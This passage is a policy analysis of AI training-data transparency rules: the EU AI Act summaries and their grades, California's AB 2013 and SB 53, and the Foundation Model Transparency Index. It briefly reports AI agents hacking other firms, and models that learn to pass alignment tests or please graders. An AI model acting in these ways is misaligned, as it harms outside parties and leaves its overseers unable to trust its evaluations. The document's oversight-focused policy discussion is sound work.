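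The method is a reasonable test of whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but a weaker test of openness about preference feedback, because only 28 of the 242 questions deal with synthetic data and other sources. A developer that answers "no" at the start of a section can skip the rest of it without losing points. Outsiders can judge whether an answer is clear, but usually not whether it is true. The researchers also count the template's optional fields, so a developer can get a mediocre grade without having broken the law.

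In January 2026, only four public summaries and a similar document from Microsoft were found. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab had graded 38 of them and thought about 20 more were missing. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

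Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. The lab also reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template includes a request for them. Some answers were too vague to rely on. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did so for a particular model.

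The AI Accountability Lab's later list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The lab graded only the summaries, so DeepSeek got lower grades than Google even though it has published much more elsewhere about V4's post-training than Google has about Gemini 3 Pro's. The grades are therefore a poor guide to which developer is more open about how its model learned its preferences.

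The same list shows 46 models with missing summaries, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. This number is less certain than the count of published summaries, because the rules let a developer use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, and outsiders often can't tell whether they would be.

### From missing summaries to formal requests

For the first year, the obligation had little visible effect on the largest developers. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European digital policy group Open Future, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models in the EU after the rules took effect, without a proper summary for any of them. All three had signed the EU's code of practice, which includes this obligation. Open Future suspected that they were waiting for someone else to go first while there was no penalty for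 delay. It suggested another reason for the delay, which was that complete summaries would reveal that the big developers pre-train on nearly the same public data. That reason would not apply to preference data, which developers mostly collect themselves.

In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not reply. Two months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz still found no summaries from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

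The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risks received additional questions.

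Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the European Commission's requests for information from AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had received requests. A company that fails to answer can get a second request and then a fine.

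Enforcement seems to have had some effect. In early August, the Dublin researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Their later list also includes summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. But most of the new summaries from large developers have the same middling grades as the old ones, so the threat of fines may have increased the number of summaries more than it improved their quality.

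In October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in such cases. These accounts report no fines, and none of the questions Virkkunen described was about human feedback or rewards.

### California's two laws

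California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including how they acquired the data, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning. Developers must describe the types of labels in labelled datasets, so they might have to state that some labels record which response was preferred, but they do not have to disclose who chose the labels.

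*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early statements as broad and vague, and calls such statements "transparency theater", a term from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. "Human-labelled" could refer to the step grades in PRM800K, to comparisons between chat responses, or to tags on photographs.

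Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed. LawAI, a legal research group, says the outcome may depend on how strictly the appeals court reviews the law under the First Amendment. US courts usually review a law more leniently if it only requires a company to state plain facts about its product.

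The decision could affect other disclosure laws too. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, which supports a brief against xAI, warns that a federal transparency law would probably face the same challenge, and compares AB 2013 to rules about what's in breakfast cereal. That analogy suits a rule requiring developers to disclose how many comparisons people made, which is a plain fact, better than one requiring them to justify their choices. Lawmakers who want explanations may therefore be taking a bigger legal risk.

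SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to describe their training data, rewards or human feedback. Developers may describe some training when explaining how they reduce a risk, but they can decide how much detail to give.

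SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer near the threshold therefore has to count the operations it used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to publish the total.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly university researchers led from Stanford has published since 2023, covers human feedback in more detail than either law. It scores developers on 100 questions, including one about the five largest sources of new data made by people, one about the instructions those people received, and one about their pay, location and legal protections. The question about instructions is especially useful because instructions shape annotators' choices.

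*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers added questions and raised the standard for several others, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points.

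The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, often including facts they had never published. In 2025, the researchers had to collect the information for 6 of the 13 companies. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

Some developers did become more secretive, though. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 under the same new questions. Stricter questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped in 2025. The average score was still slightly above the 37 points of 2023.

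IBM scored 95, so high scores are possible. A middle group that includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek averaged 36. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### What developers should disclose, and to whom

The most detailed proposal for disclosing human feedback is older than any of these rules. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how they selected and trained the people who gave feedback, how they chose the examples for people to judge, what form the feedback took, and how consistent it was. They also ask for details of how developers fitted and tested the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper includes most of this information, while Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro includes none of it. An updated list would also need to cover model judges,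 their instructions, and whether they could see the chain of thought.

Orr doubts that more detailed lists of data would be enough. A list shows what a developer used but not why, and Orr argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story. For example, a summary could correctly name HelpSteer3 and its number of annotators without mentioning that NVIDIA discarded dissenting ratings.

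Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, makes a related proposal about safety testing. Developers would use a public classification to report choices such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing. They could still choose as they liked, but the AI Office could compare their choices. The same approach could work for rewards. Every developer might state, for instance, whether its graders favored helpfulness or honesty when they had to choose between them.

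In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluator METR, writes that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. One problem is that outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions.

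Publication would also help competitors learn from each other's safety work, since private exchanges between them are legally and socially difficult. It would also let others judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to hire a sympathetic one. Cotra accepts some limits on publication. For example, METR described its methods in a report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but did not publish its prompts or code.

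Cost is a common objection to disclosure rules. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that funds AI startups, argues in *AI Model Facts* that mandates hurt small companies most because they have fewer lawyers to check that every statement is accurate. Small and nonprofit developers have most of the best grades for their EU summaries, which is evidence against this argument, at least for the current template. However, most of these developers were already open about their data, so a small company with secrets to protect might find the work harder. The EU template lets smaller companies list fewer web domains, and a rule on preference data could similarly let them report rough shares instead of exact counts.

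The need for secrecy better justifies withholding datasets and reward code than withholding who made the comparisons. Developers may also fear lawsuits, and Orr notes that copyright cases give them a reason to stay vague about their data. That reason is strong for scraped books but weak for comparisons that a developer paid people to make, so preference data should be one of the easier things to disclose.

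The objection that developers will game the rules is the hardest to answer. A company could write a long, clear entry that gets a good grade and still leaves out whatever is embarrassing. Adding more questions would not by itself prevent this. If developers published every test and rubric, later models might learn from the text how to please their graders. Developers should therefore keep some tests private and show them only to outside evaluators.

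A few sentences would be enough for the public summary, as in this invented entry: "Contractors in four countries made about 60% of the preference comparisons, and an earlier version of the model made the rest. Graders saw only final answers, except in about 2% of training episodes." Outsiders would learn far more about a model's feedback from this than from Google's summary.

Readers could not check such an entry themselves, but the AI Office can request the technical documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act and compare it with the summary. If a developer writes that people made most of its comparisons but its records show that a model did, the Office could require a correction.
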